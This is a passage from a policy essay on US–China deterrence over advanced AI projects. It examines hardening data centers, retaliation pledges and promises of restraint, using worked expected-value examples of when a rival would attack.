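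Mazarr gives no estimate of what this would cost. The main drawback of the promise is that the United States would give up the option of sabotaging a Chinese project that was about to succeed. If officials studied that option, as Stokes recommends, the promise would be harder to believe.

### Hardening and the temptation to attack early

Advocates of MAIM see hardening differently, since their proposal needs data centers to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to limit how much they fortify these facilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that pursuing a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes", and visible construction work would show China that the window was closing. The blog critique of Rideout similarly argues that Beijing could misread hardening as preparation for a breakout.

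Protection could provoke the attack it is meant to defeat. Suppose, for example, that China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States will make a bid for dominance next year. If it does, an attack would be worth 50 to China. China would lose 10 on average from retaliation.

If American data centers stay vulnerable, China can wait and attack only if the bid comes, which is worth 0.3 × (50 − 10) = 12. Attacking now, before knowing whether the bid will come, is worth 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5, so China waits. If the United States instead starts work that will make its data centers invulnerable by next year, waiting is worth nothing, because China will no longer be able to attack. Attacking now is still worth 5, so China attacks.

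Either of the other measures could prevent this. If a pledge raised the expected loss from retaliation from 10 to 20, attacking now would be worth −5. If assurance halved China's estimate of the chance of an American bid, attacking now would be worth −2.5. This is a strong practical argument for a pledge, at least while the United States is still strengthening its data centers. It also suggests offering assurances before construction starts.

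The kind of protection also affects how suspicious it looks. Better cybersecurity keeps out criminals as well as saboteurs, and backup sites help ordinary customers during a power cut, so both have innocent explanations. An underground bunker for the country's largest training cluster is harder to explain. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. The United States could combine that openness with hardening, making a site hard to destroy but easy to inspect. Inspectors could then confirm that nobody there was running an intelligence recursion. But they might also learn where the site was weakest, and their visits would reassure China only if it believed there were no secret sites.

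Hardening can also make the remaining attacks worse. If American networks become too secure for a quiet cyberattack and China is still determined to stop the project, it may turn to missiles. For this reason, Delaney suggested that supporters of MAIM forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. However, missiles are easier to trace and more likely to bring the promised retaliation, so hardening would also strengthen deterrence against all but the most desperate attackers.

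Resilience also weakens one motive for retaliating. Voters will be less angry about an attack that delays a project by a week than about one that ruins it, so China may doubt that a severe response would follow. But a much milder threat is enough to deter an attack that achieves so little, and if the AI industry is still working, the president can take the time to find out who was responsible.

### A severe pledge and a promise of restraint together

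Taken literally, the pledge to retaliate and the promise of safety support each other, because together they mean that China will suffer if it attacks and be safe if it doesn't. But China also has to consider what kind of government would say both, and one that planned to dominate the world would certainly want to protect its project until it was finished.

Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the American government is aggressive. An aggressive government would be sure to make a retaliation pledge, and a restrained one would make it 60% of the time. When China hears the pledge, its estimate should rise to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 42%. If the president adds a speech promising restraint, which either kind of government would give, the estimate stays at 42%. Suppose the United States instead adopts a measure that 80% of restrained governments would accept but only 30% of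 aggressive ones would, such as admitting foreign inspectors. The estimate then falls to about 21%, below the 30% China started with.

So a severe pledge probably alarms a rival if only kind words accompany it. To reassure the rival, the government making the pledge can also take a step that an aggressive government would find painful. Patell and Guest's analysis suggests that such steps are rare, because an aggressive government has so much to gain by pretending to be peaceful. Penalties that would make aggression unprofitable for any government are a safer basis for reassurance than attempts to prove good character.

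Preparing to carry out the pledge can also alarm China. A cyber unit ready to disable Chinese data centers in retaliation could instead disable them in a surprise attack, as could missiles within range. Sanctions that apply only after a finding of sabotage are less ambiguous.

Some measures that make the assurance more credible make the threat less credible. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials known for their restraint, but China might then doubt that those officials would carry out a severe threat. Requiring Congress to approve any use of force would have the same effect. A law requiring approval only for first strikes would avoid this by leaving the president free to retaliate, but the two governments would have to agree on who had struck first. If the United States retaliated against China for sabotage that someone else had carried out, Beijing would see the retaliation as the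 first strike that the United States had promised never to make.
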